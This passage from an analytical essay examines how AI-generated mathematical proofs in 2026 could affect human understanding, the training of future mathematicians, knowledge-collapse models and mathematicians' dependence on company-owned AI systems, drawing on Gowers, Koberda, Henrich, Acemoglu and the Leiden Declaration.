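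Go players remain far weaker than the programs, but they play better than they did before the programs existed. So human understanding need not decline when machines surpass people. Mathematicians have two disadvantages, however. A mathematician who misunderstands a proof may not find out for years, whereas a Go player who misunderstands an idea soon loses games. And the October release covered problems from across mathematics, whereas Go players all study the same game.

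### An explanation for anyone who asks

If an AI system could explain any proof at any level to anyone who asked, the backlog might matter much less, since nobody would have to digest a result until someone needed it. Some mathematicians already work partly this way. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics and making use of years of notes marked for "later".

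When an AI model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three others to find mistakes in it, then reads it critically. The models' agreement does not prove the argument correct, because their errors are not independent, but their objections often save time. This works because Idrissi is a professional mathematician who can judge the objections.

Even a perfect explanation may leave the listener understanding little. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral mathematician in India, asks in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026) whether someone who needs "a translator at every step" ever truly hears what mathematics says. The answer depends on whether the translator also teaches. If a number theorist can prove a similar theorem without the AI system's help after a week of its explanations, the system has taught them, and the understanding is their own. If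 they have to go back to the system with every new question, they can obtain explanations but don't yet have the abilities that understanding consists of.

People also learn from looking for an answer, and an immediate explanation can cut the search short. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with cubes and looked at the differences between neighbouring ones:

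```
cubes                 1   8   27   64   125
differences             7   19   37   61
differences again         12   18   24
and again                    6    6
```

He noticed that the second row of differences goes up in equal steps. He then tried other powers and found a general rule. If you start with the *n*th powers and keep taking differences, you eventually reach a row in which every number is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. For cubes, that number is 6.

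An AI system could have told the boy straight away that Leonhard Euler had proved the theorem for cubes more than 200 years earlier. He would have learned something more advanced but might never have found the rule. This story is one person's memory, which Gowers admits is partly a reconstruction, and he became an exceptional mathematician. A good tutor might have given him a hint instead of the proof. So how an AI system explains things, and whether people choose to work on a problem themselves first, matter as much as whether the system can explain it.

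Explanations on request have another drawback for the community. A lecture or textbook gives many people the same account, so they can correct it, argue about it and build on it. If a thousand people discuss the same proof in private conversations, each may come away with a slightly different version, and the conversations are lost unless someone writes them up. Explanations on request can meet the weaker standard that a trained person could come to understand a result, but a community understands it only if people share what they have learned.

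### Results too large for one person

Some results might be too large for anyone to understand, however good the explanation. Logicians have known since the 1930s that some theorems have no proof short enough for a person to read. Suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of any statement, a limit on how long its shortest proof could be if it had one. The computer could then tell whether the statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can tell this for every statement in a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic. So no program can calculate such a limit, and some fairly short statements have only enormously long proofs.

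This does not show that any theorem people care about is out of reach. New axioms can make some proofs shorter, and the first proof found is often much longer than it needs to be. The Riemann proof, for example, seemed too long to read in a lifetime, but within five days it had been shortened enough for a person to read. At a minute a line, the original code would take 140 years to read, the readable edition of the shortened proof two and a half years, and the compact edition less than eight months. Lines in the shorter editions may well be harder to read, so the actual saving in time is probably smaller.

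A proof can also be too long for one person to understand but not for a community. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI system produces. He compares this to the classification of finite simple groups and does not think it is necessarily a defect. The comparison is fair if a proof divides into parts that people can connect. Alpöge puts a written version of his proof at 60,000 pages. Suppose a proof of that length consisted of 600 parts of 100 pages, each with a one-page conclusion that the other parts relied on. Somebody could then read 600 pages and see how the whole argument worked, while specialists vouched for the details.

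Machines don't need to divide a proof in this way. If each part depended on thousands of details inside the others, no outline could be much shorter than the proof, and specialists could not connect their parts. As long as they had an AI system, it could answer any question they thought to ask, but human memory and lifespan would limit how much of the argument they could ever put together.

Nobody has shown that any machine result from 2026 is of this kind. People have understood some of the results well enough to use them, and most of the others have so far lacked only expert time and interest. People can keep a full understanding of results like these if specialists are willing to do the work. Otherwise, that understanding will exist only on demand, even though the proofs may be well within human reach.

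## Training successors, and how understanding is lost

Only trained people can make sense of a machine's results, and they all eventually retire or die, so people keep understanding a field only if each generation of experts trains the next. This need for training is missing from the continuity argument, according to which a field that nobody understands is a slightly more extreme case of one that few people understand.

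In July 2026 Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, imagined a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else, in a world without AI. All the literature survives, but nobody knows what to do with it. Gowers thinks reviving mathematics would be extremely difficult and take decades. He then imagined a world with AI and no pandemic, in which people simply stop putting in the years of effort needed to become an expert. After a decade or two, the literature might be vastly larger, with no community that shares an understanding of it. Nearly all of mathematics would be like the areas that now exist only in old papers nobody reads.

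A subfield with five experts is fragile, but those five can train fifty more. Once the last one has died, a newcomer has to reconstruct from papers what an expert could have explained in an afternoon. So for a community that relies on human teachers, going from five experts to none is a different kind of change from going from fifty to five.

AI might make lost understanding easier to recover. The survivors of Gowers's pandemic have only books, but people in his other story could question a system that can draw on the whole literature and have a proof assistant check their exercises. They would still lack a reason to spend years studying mathematics and an experienced person to tell them which parts were worth the trouble. Training a mathematician takes so long that it is too early to know whether an AI system could do it without any human experts.

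### What experts don't write down

Books are not enough to train successors because experts have tacit knowledge, or know-how that they have not written down and mostly pass on in person. In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Koberda (2026) gives examples from mathematics, such as which approaches have quietly failed and which conjectures experts actually believe.

For their 1995 article *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at American nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers explained that equations and computer programs could not settle every question about a new design. They also needed judgment, for example about whether a change was small enough that earlier tests still applied. They had acquired this judgment over years of working with experienced colleagues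 and seeing how their own predictions turned out. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, people would lose some of the ability, even if the documents survived, and later designers would have to reinvent it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that the Soviet Union and Britain each needed years to build a plutonium bomb, even though Soviet physicists had a detailed description of the American one from the spy Klaus Fuchs and several British physicists had worked on it. This is weaker evidence than the interviews, because much of that time went into producing plutonium.

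In a later case, the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads needed a classified material in the 2000s that it had last made in the 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the process delayed the programme by a year and cost $69 million. Engineers eventually found that the original material had worked partly because of an impurity. The people who first made the material had not known the impurity was important, so even careful notes would not have recorded its role.

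Mathematicians nearly lost the proof of a central theorem in a similar way, Michael Freedman's disc embedding theorem from the early 1980s, which is about discs in four-dimensional spaces. In five or more dimensions, a small push is enough to stop a disc from crossing itself, but in four it can leave crossings at isolated points, and attempts to remove them tend to create new ones. Freedman added layers of discs to deal with the new crossings, repeated this infinitely many times, and proved that under certain conditions the result contains a disc with no crossings. He used this to classify a large family of four-dimensional spaces and won a Fields Medal in 1986.

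Topologists kept citing the theorem for decades, but only a handful could explain the whole proof. Freedman's original paper was very condensed, and newcomers found a later book by Freedman and Frank Quinn hard to follow without help. In 2013 Freedman gave lectures on the proof to an audience in Bonn. Younger mathematicians turned them into a book of nearly 500 pages, *The Disc Embedding Theorem* (2021), edited by Stefan Behrens, Boldizsár Kalmár and colleagues. Like the group theorists who began a second-generation proof of their classification, they wrote it while people who understood the argument could still answer questions.

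Without those people, the theorem would have been in roughly the position of the Riemann proof in November 2026. But Freedman's proof would have got there through neglect, and at any time in those forty years someone could have reversed that by asking him, which isn't possible with a proof that no person has ever understood.

### How many learners a skill needs

A few experts preserved the understanding of Freedman's proof, but a skill may decline if too few people learn it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of this decline in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), and other researchers have since applied it to science. Henrich wanted to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost several technologies after rising seas cut them off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools there that are at least 18,000 years old. The tools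 become rarer and cruder from about 8,000 years ago and disappear about 3,500 years ago.

In Henrich's model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most fall short, because a skill like making nets is hard to work out by watching. A few do better than their teacher, through luck or a successful experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is

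−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Here α is the loss in copying, meaning how far the most common result falls below the teacher's skill. It is large for skills that are hard to imitate. The spread of the learners' results is β, and ln *N* is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. Each learner is one more chance of an exceptional result, so the best of a large group tends to be better than the best of a small one. (The 0.577 is a constant that comes from the lopsided curve Henrich assumed for the results.)

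Suppose α is 7 and β is 1. Skill then rises by about 0.5 per generation with 1,000 learners, falls by 1.8 with 100, and holds steady with about 615. The number of learners needed to maintain a skill depends heavily on how hard the skill is. If α is 10, it rises to about 12,400, and if α is 3, it falls to 11. Henrich uses this to explain why people in Tasmania kept or even improved simple skills while losing complex ones.

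Critics have questioned both the evidence and the mathematics. Some archaeologists doubt that fishing was lost, because the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites the anthropologist Dwight Read, who found small populations that maintained very complex technologies. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* argues more broadly that data from hunter-gatherers obviously contradict such models. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools.

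According to *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Bentley and O'Brien suggested that Henrich's mathematical result may depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that learners' results follow a lopsided curve. If they followed an ordinary bell curve, extra learners would add less to the best result. The second is that everyone finds and copies the most skilled person, when people may copy whoever is nearby or popular. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) changed the definition of complexity. They found that population size matters much less under Herbert Simon's definition, and that the available evidence can't show which definition is right.

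The figure of 615 is certainly not the number of mathematicians a subfield needs, since a handful of people preserved the disc embedding theorem for forty years. Unlike a Tasmanian toolmaker, mathematicians can check what they have learned against a written proof, and errors in a proof don't accumulate as flaws in a knot might. Mathematicians also don't measure skill on a single scale or all learn from one master.

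The model fits the tacit part of mathematics better, because students pick up judgment by imitating people who have it. In the model, if digestion produces a clearer account of a theory and so reduces α from 7 to 6, the number of learners needed to maintain the skill falls from 615 to about 227. An AI tutor might have the same effect. But if it taught everyone to think alike, it would also reduce β, and with it the chance that some student would surpass the teacher.

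### Models of knowledge collapse

Henrich takes the number of learners as given. Several economists and social scientists have asked how AI might change people's willingness to learn, and some have concluded that it could lead to a "knowledge collapse", though they mean different things by the phrase.

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) describes the danger as a narrowing of public knowledge. He simulated 25 people who repeatedly choose between learning in the traditional way, learning more easily from AI, and not learning at all. Traditional learners sample the whole range of truth, including its rare and eccentric parts, while AI users sample only the middle. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge, and each new generation assumes that the range it inherits is all there is.

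Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI was no cheaper than traditional learning, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. Public knowledge narrowed less when people quickly noticed that the neglected parts had become valuable. Without new generations, people lost some rare knowledge, but the loss did not grow.

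Peterson describes truth as a statistical distribution, which he calls a metaphor, and his result assumes that AI supplies only the middle of it. That assumption was reasonable for chatbots in 2024, but it poorly describes the OpenAI model that refuted the unit distance conjecture. The part of the simulation about generations is more relevant to mathematics. Thurston's first subject lost its researchers because advisers told students to stay away from it, and students who see nobody working on a subject may reasonably infer that it isn't worth learning.

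*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) focuses more on effort. In its model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as a patient's symptoms. Someone who works hard on a case learns about it and adds a little to general knowledge, which everyone in the community shares. People are rewarded only for getting their own case right, so they ignore the benefit to others. When an AI system gives them information about their case, they make less effort.

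General knowledge also goes out of date, because the world changes. In a simplified version of the economists' equation,

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *d*,

where *X* is how precise general knowledge is now, *E* is what people's effort adds, *d* is how much the world changes, and *X*′ is the precision that the next generation inherits. If *X* and *E* are both 1 and *d* is 0.5, then 1/*X*′ is ½ + 0.5, so *X*′ is 1 again and knowledge holds steady. If AI permanently halves *E*, knowledge declines, but it levels off at about 0.78.

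In the model, general knowledge collapses only if its decline leads people to make even less effort. Effort becomes less rewarding as general knowledge declines, because specific facts are useless without it, just as facts about a patient are useless to a doctor who knows no medicine. Whether the decline spirals depends on how strongly people respond to the lower reward. The critical value is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward for effort makes people cut their effort by about 4%.

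The threshold is 4 because, when general knowledge is scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If *X* falls to a hundredth of an already low level, the effort needed falls to a ten-thousandth. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people choose falls only to a hundredth, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to a millionth, and knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero.

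With an elasticity above 4, a community can settle at either a high level of general knowledge or none, depending on where it starts. Once AI passes a certain accuracy, the community always ends up with none. With a lower elasticity, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but the community can't get stuck with none. In both cases, more accurate AI generally benefits people up to a point and harms them beyond it. In a summary of the research, the MIT Stone Center describes a policy of banning such AI until knowledge recovers, then permanently capping its accuracy. Better ways of sharing what people learn are a less drastic remedy, and in the model they always benefit people.

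Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured the elasticity that all this depends on. An elasticity of 4, which is high, means that people who lose 10% of the reward cut their effort by a third. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, and they don't abandon their training just because a machine gives good answers.

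Kallel and El Louadi do find some support for the mechanism. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats. Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that the proposed cap would work, because no company wants to make its own product worse and governments would struggle to verify an international limit.

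Their most important objection is that, in the basic model, AI cannot add to general knowledge. AlphaFold has already added predicted protein structures that all biologists can use. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include AI-generated data. Knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but similar results hold as long as the data can't fully replace human effort.

In mathematics, this objection is right about theorems but mostly irrelevant to understanding. AI systems added hundreds of results in 2026, so the stock of theorems is not at risk of collapsing. But the number of people who can explain them could shrink, and a new theorem doesn't add to that number until somebody learns it.

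Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no older generation. Everyone in it lives for one period and learns only to solve their own problem. In real communities, some experienced people work mainly to pass on what they know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who improve other people's chances after they stop having children themselves. AI doesn't remove the reward for this work, because these people don't do it to get an answer. In the model, even a few of them would keep general knowledge above zero.

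Mathematics has many such people, including lecturers and editors, and *The Disc Embedding Theorem* was written by some of them. In Robbins's model, grandmothers can maintain a stock of knowledge just by contributing to it, but teachers also need students, because nobody can maintain understanding in a community where no one wants to learn.

In some other models, good habits make more of a difference. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations of Rogers' paradox by Collins and colleagues. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, but when the world changes, a population with many copiers ends up no better off on average than one with none, because too few people collect fresh information. Collins and colleagues found that the paradox persists when people can also copy an AI system, but disappears when people notice that a copied answer has failed and learn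 for themselves instead. In mathematics, though, people usually need training to notice that an answer has failed.

### What people learn when AI does the work

In these models, people learn less when AI does more, and experimenters have begun to test this assumption. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, and its effect on learning seems to depend on which task a person hands over.

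*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), is the study closest to mathematics. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in one of three ways and then sat an exam without help. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version that teachers helped design, which gave hints and avoided giving away answers. The rest had only their books and notes.

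| | Practice problems, compared with books only | Exam without AI, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer and did not realise they had learned less. The hints prevented the harm, but the large improvement in practice did not carry over to the exam either.

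In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues studied 194 Harvard physics students who learned one topic in class and another at home from an AI tutor. The instructors had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor and told it to guide students through them one step at a time. Typical students learned more than twice as much from the tutor as in class, and in less time. The result is impressive because the class used well-tested teaching methods, but the students took the tests immediately after the lessons, so the study didn't measure how much they remembered later.

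Adults learning on the job can have the same difficulty as the Turkish students. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who let it write the code.

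The most widely reported study provides weaker evidence. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays. People who used a language model had less connected activity, and most could not quote from the essay they had just written. When they later had to write without the model, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi note that the study was small and that neuroscientists dispute whether less connected activity means any impairment.

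People who are already experts may lose skill too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so something else that changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients, may explain the drop.

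On the other hand, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that customer-support workers with an AI assistant solved about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. The workers kept some of this improvement when the assistant was out of service, which suggests they had learned from its advice.

In these experiments, people learned less when an AI system did the thing they were supposed to be learning, and sometimes learned more when it made them do that thing themselves. The results therefore do not support the claim that using AI makes people worse at thinking in general. All the experiments used material that somebody already knew how to teach, and none followed people for anything like the five years of a doctorate. They give reason for caution about letting AI do the work that doctoral students are supposed to learn from, but they do not measure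 how AI affects doctoral training.

### Training mathematicians who could do without the machine

Koberda similarly distinguishes productive from premature offloading. Offloading is productive when a mathematician has a machine do a routine calculation, which frees attention without weakening the competence that the mathematician's judgment depends on. It is premature when a student hands over a task that would have built that competence. The same request can therefore be sensible for a professor and harmful for a beginner.

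When Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, was a student, his adviser, Peter Sarnak, gave him a series of very hard problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Tsimerman would think about one for a few months and report that he had got nowhere. Sarnak would say "Great" and give him another. He wanted Tsimerman to learn where the difficulties were and develop an intuition for where answers might lie. A student who gave the same problems to an AI system might get solutions but miss most of what Sarnak was trying to teach.

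Koberda proposes that doctoral students work in two modes. In independent mode, they would do without AI whenever it could perform the skill they were trying to learn. In augmented mode, they would use it freely, even aggressively, for research. Independent work is meant to ensure that "there remains a mathematician capable of using" the tools, and Koberda sees no moral merit in abstaining from AI. Koberda cites a related proposal by David Glickenstein, who would normally keep AI out of timed qualifying exams and set other tasks in which students use AI and then check, correct and defend the result.

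The doctoral thesis would also change. A strong thesis used to be good evidence that its author had become a mathematician, but a reader can no longer tell from a finished proof how much of it the author understands. Koberda would still ask for a substantial result, but would also have the student explain where the problem came from, which approaches failed, what other mathematicians should learn from the work, and which tasks a machine did. The oral defence would count for more. Examiners might change an assumption and ask which steps fail, or have the student rebuild part of the argument on the spot.

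A defence like this would test understanding fairly directly, since students must explain, use and extend what they have written. Koberda notes that oral exams favour confident people and fluent speakers, so a defence should be only one part of the evidence. Koberda also warns that if departments valued judgment and taste more than theorems, famous professors could gain too much power to decide who has those qualities. Counting theorems was a crude way to assess students, but it allowed unknown students to succeed.

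Koberda leaves open exactly how departments should keep students from offloading work to machines too early. Working that out will take evidence and years of experience. Students also have a reason to avoid independent work. If committees keep hiring people for their theorems, a student who spends six months failing at a problem will lose out to one who spends that time directing a machine. The training can work only if mathematicians also change what they reward, as Koberda recommends. Gowers, too, would give most of the credit for a machine's solution to the person who digests it.

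### Who will want to learn

A field can train successors only if people enrol. Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students. He expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he worries about preparing students for a career that may not exist. He says he loves solving hard problems and being the first to solve them. In May 2026 he wrote that if that were no longer possible, many people who enjoy mathematics in the same way "might not want to do it anymore".

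If someone's whole reward is being the first to solve a problem, and machines always get there first, then the reward and the effort both fall to zero, whatever the elasticity in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. People who mainly want to understand things are in a better position, because a machine that understands a theorem doesn't prevent them from understanding it. Chess and Go players also carry on although programs can beat them, but they compete in tournaments that exclude programs, and research mathematics has no such tournaments.

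There is still little evidence on how many people will train as mathematicians. American universities have recently awarded roughly 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics. Changes in students' plans will take years to affect that number, because most people who finished in 2026 enrolled in about 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Applications would show a change sooner, but they may also fall because of research funding cuts unrelated to AI. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, notes that the US National Science Foundation opened a new institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics while the budgets of all its sister institutes were shrinking. Collas (2026) asks whether anyone will keep funding the long process by which people come to share an understanding, since institutions have never known how to price it.

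At a press conference in July 2026, Tsimerman advised young people to keep learning because nobody knows how the world will turn out, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. That is sound advice for one student, and the same uncertainty could justify a society paying to train mathematicians it may not need. Koberda compares mathematicians to airline pilots, who must be able to take over from an autopilot that usually flies the plane well.

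Careers in mathematics are long, so a field that stops recruiting by mistake may have time to start again. Suppose a subfield has 120 experts, spread evenly over careers of 40 years, and stops recruiting. Three retire each year, which leaves 90 after ten years and 60 after twenty. Those 60 could still train successors, although the youngest would be halfway through their careers. On these figures, the subfield would not lose all its experts within Gowers's decade or two through a lack of students alone. Working mathematicians would have to leave as well, and Tsimerman, at 38, has already moved much of his research to AI safety.

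## Who sets the questions and who can refuse the answers

A field could have plenty of experts who have little say over what they investigate or believe. Suppose one company's AI system produced every new theorem in number theory, with explanations that number theorists could follow. They would understand their field, but the company would decide which problems the system worked on, which results to publish and who could ask the system questions. The number theorists would have lost much of their epistemic agency, which is their ability to direct and question what they believe.

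### Governing one's dependence

In her 2013 paper *Epistemic Agency*, the philosopher Catherine Elgin based an account of this capacity on Immanuel Kant's ethics. Kant thought that moral agents should act as if they were making laws for a community they belonged to. In Elgin's account, people who investigate something together likewise make the rules, methods and standards that bind them, and they answer to one another for what they accept. Open-mindedness, rigour and other intellectual virtues equip them to do this. So students have to learn a discipline's standards, and also to think of themselves as sharing responsibility for those standards and able to help change them.

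Mathematicians helped make the rules of their field when they argued about whether to accept Appel and Haken's computer proof, and they are doing so again with Lean. But hardly anyone helps make the rules in more than one or two fields, and everyone has beliefs about many others.

Hadari and Koberda's account of epistemic self-governance covers those other beliefs too. They define it as people's ability to take a meaningful part in choosing their questions, their standards for assessing claims, their interpretations of what they know, and their commitments. It is "the ability to govern one's own epistemic dependencies" and does not require independence, which they consider an incoherent ideal because knowledge depends on trusting other people, texts and instruments. They practised a form of this themselves when they used ChatGPT to search the literature and refine their ideas, disclosed that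 they had, and kept responsibility for the arguments.

Hadari and Koberda draw on Philip Pettit to explain how even a reliable source can be a threat. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that freedom means not being dominated, and that people can be dominated without any interference. A slave with a kind master may never receive an order, but has to stay in the master's favour because the master could give one at any moment. Hadari and Koberda apply this to belief, arguing that a community loses a form of intellectual autonomy if it depends entirely on systems that it "cannot question, scrutinize, replace, or govern", even if those systems are extremely reliable.

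One objection is that only someone with a will can dominate anyone. A drought limits what farmers can do but does not dominate them, and it is unclear whether an AI system has a will. This matters little in practice, because the company behind the system does have one, and it can withdraw the system, change it, raise its price or decide who may use it.

A better objection is that a mathematician has much less to lose than a slave. Losing access to every AI model tomorrow would leave mathematicians no worse off than they were a few years ago, as long as they can still work without the models. If they lose that ability, the company's power over them grows, even if the company behaves the same.

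### Four tests

Hadari and Koberda do not define their four verbs, but they suggest a test for each. People can question a source if they can ask for its reasons and follow up on the answers. They can scrutinise it if they can find out whether the source and its reasons are sound. They can replace it if they can get what they need elsewhere, and govern it if they have some say in the rules it works under.

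| | Layperson relying on mathematicians | Mathematician relying on a colleague | Either relying on a company's AI model | Either relying on a published formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Rarely | Yes | Yes, at any hour | No |
| Scrutinise | Mostly through other mathematicians | Yes, given time | Some answers, but not the model | Yes, with a proof checker |
| Replace | Yes | Usually | Only with another company's model, for the strongest systems | Yes, with another copy or checker |
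| Govern | Weakly, through public funding | Yes, through journals and hiring | Hardly at all | Partly, through open software |

A layperson has little direct control over mathematicians. Few would reply to a stranger's questions, and the stranger might not understand the reply. Laypeople are protected because mathematicians work for many employers in many countries, and any mathematician can publish a refutation. The literature is also open to anyone willing to spend years learning to read it. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, count this openness among the values of their field. An argument may be extremely hard, but "in principle no proprietary knowledge or equipment should be required to understand" it. Voters also have some indirect influence over mathematicians' work, because governments fund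 much of it.

A mathematician who relies on a colleague can do all four things. Katz questioned Wiles about his proof until a flaw came to light, and other mathematicians could read the proof or look for a different one. Mathematicians also run the journals and appoint one another. Frank Calegari argues in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026) that they should put their efforts into hiring, publishing and training, over which they have far more control than over "trillion-dollar companies".

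AI models are the easiest to question, because they can answer a layperson's twentieth follow-up as readily as the first. But people outside the company that built a model can examine only its output. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, gives the example of Google DeepMind's Aletheia in his essay *Knowledge Collapse* (Boston Review, June 2026). The company presented Aletheia's proof of a theorem in algebraic geometry as completely autonomous, but commercial secrecy and non-disclosure agreements cover the model's training, so outsiders can't tell how much the proof depended on work by paid experts.

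Competition offers some protection, since a mathematician who distrusts one company's model can consult another's. But competition doesn't give people access to a model that its owner has not released. Anyone can read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, but people outside the company could not question the model that wrote them.

A published formal proof has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses of a private model. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of code, and readers cannot question it about its main idea. But anyone with a large enough computer can check it using software whose source code is public, and Anthropic could not withdraw it. If the company closed tomorrow, people would have the same grounds as today for knowing that the hypothesis is true.

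The continuity argument therefore holds for anyone who relies on a formal proof to know that a theorem is true. It is much weaker for people who rely on a private model to explain theorems or find new ones. They can question the model as they would a colleague, but they can't inspect or govern it.

In December 2026 Alpöge announced solutions to a long list of major problems in number theory and wrote that the key had been finding "the right definition". In *The Singularity* (2026), Peter Woit writes that he could not find this definition, and that nearly all mathematicians now have to wait for people with the best AI agents to turn vast amounts of Lean code into something readable.

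### Intelligence on a meter

People who work for AI companies tend to describe this dependence as normal or welcome. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, giving his own views in Proofs and Prompts, calls AI another step in a history that runs from geometric construction to computer-assisted proof. He regards understanding as partly a luxury, because nature is full of things that people don't fully understand. He notes that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem. Now anyone can do it with GPS and no expertise, and he thinks nobody mourns the change.

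His GPS example is a good one, but it also supports Hadari and Koberda. GPS belongs to the United States government, which deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. People were content not to understand satellite navigation, but the European Union later built its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on one that a foreign military controlled.

In March 2026, according to Harris's essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman described "a future where intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water" that people would buy from the company on a meter. Public regulators often control what electricity and water companies charge, because households can't easily switch suppliers. If AI becomes a utility, that is a reason to regulate it like one. The company Axiom promises "a mathematical renaissance", and it may well be right about the number of results. But AI could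 become a utility or bring about a renaissance without mathematicians or the public choosing the problems.

The companies have also made a good deal of their work public. OpenAI published its October manuscripts, and Alpöge released his proof for anyone to check. Human mathematicians posed the most famous problems that the companies' systems have solved so far.

### What mathematicians have done

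The Leiden Declaration grew out of a conference in September 2025 that brought together about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others. A working group of 16 published it on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it the same day. Nine days later the declaration had more than 2,100 signatures, according to Harris (2026) in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*.

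Alper and colleagues worry that technology companies will lead mathematicians to work on questions that suit machines instead of questions that experts consider deep. Their recommendations would help people to meet all four tests:

- Professional organisations could require a human description of any central argument that a machine produced, so that there would be someone to question.
- Researchers should disclose which tools they used, which would make their work easier to scrutinise.
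- Funders should support public laboratories that are independent of industry, and governments should pay for public computing, which would give people alternatives to private models.
- Governments should regulate the industry.

The declaration is weakest on governing the companies. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians have recognised standing in universities and public policy but "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making". Mathematicians can ask companies to behave well and urge colleagues to refuse to work with those that don't. The Leiden Declaration website lists online panels, held by the Fields Institute in Toronto from September to November 2026, on how to put the recommendations into practice.

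In *Knowledge Collapse*, Harris, a member of the working group, objects to private control because he thinks mathematics makes sense only as a gift economy. Proofs, diagrams and definitions must be free for everyone to share, or he doesn't count them as mathematics. He describes an email to his department from the company Handshake AI, which offered senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model. The results would belong to whichever firm had commissioned the work. Harris calls this alienated labour, Karl Marx's term for work whose product belongs to someone else, and he takes "autonomy" in the declaration to mean the opposite.

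He borrows his title from the economic model of Acemoglu and colleagues, but he worries mainly about culture. Understanding needs a community with shared habits, and he fears that companies will replace that community with an imitation they can sell. His essay also describes a nightmare many mathematicians had, in which a machine proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines and defeats human understanding. Five months after the essay, Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines.

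Harris overstates his case when he writes that mathematics has no trade secrets. In the sixteenth century, Niccolò Tartaglia kept his method for solving cubic equations secret to win public contests, until Gerolamo Cardano published it in 1545. Mathematicians came to share their methods because they changed what they rewarded. This is mildly encouraging, since people can defend or rebuild openness that they built once. AI companies have also published many of their theorems, so Harris's complaint applies better to the models than to the results. He points to alternatives, including a project with Swiss public funding and a hundred-line program that researchers wrote on a laptop. But such small projects are unlikely to replace the systems that solved the largest problems of 2026.

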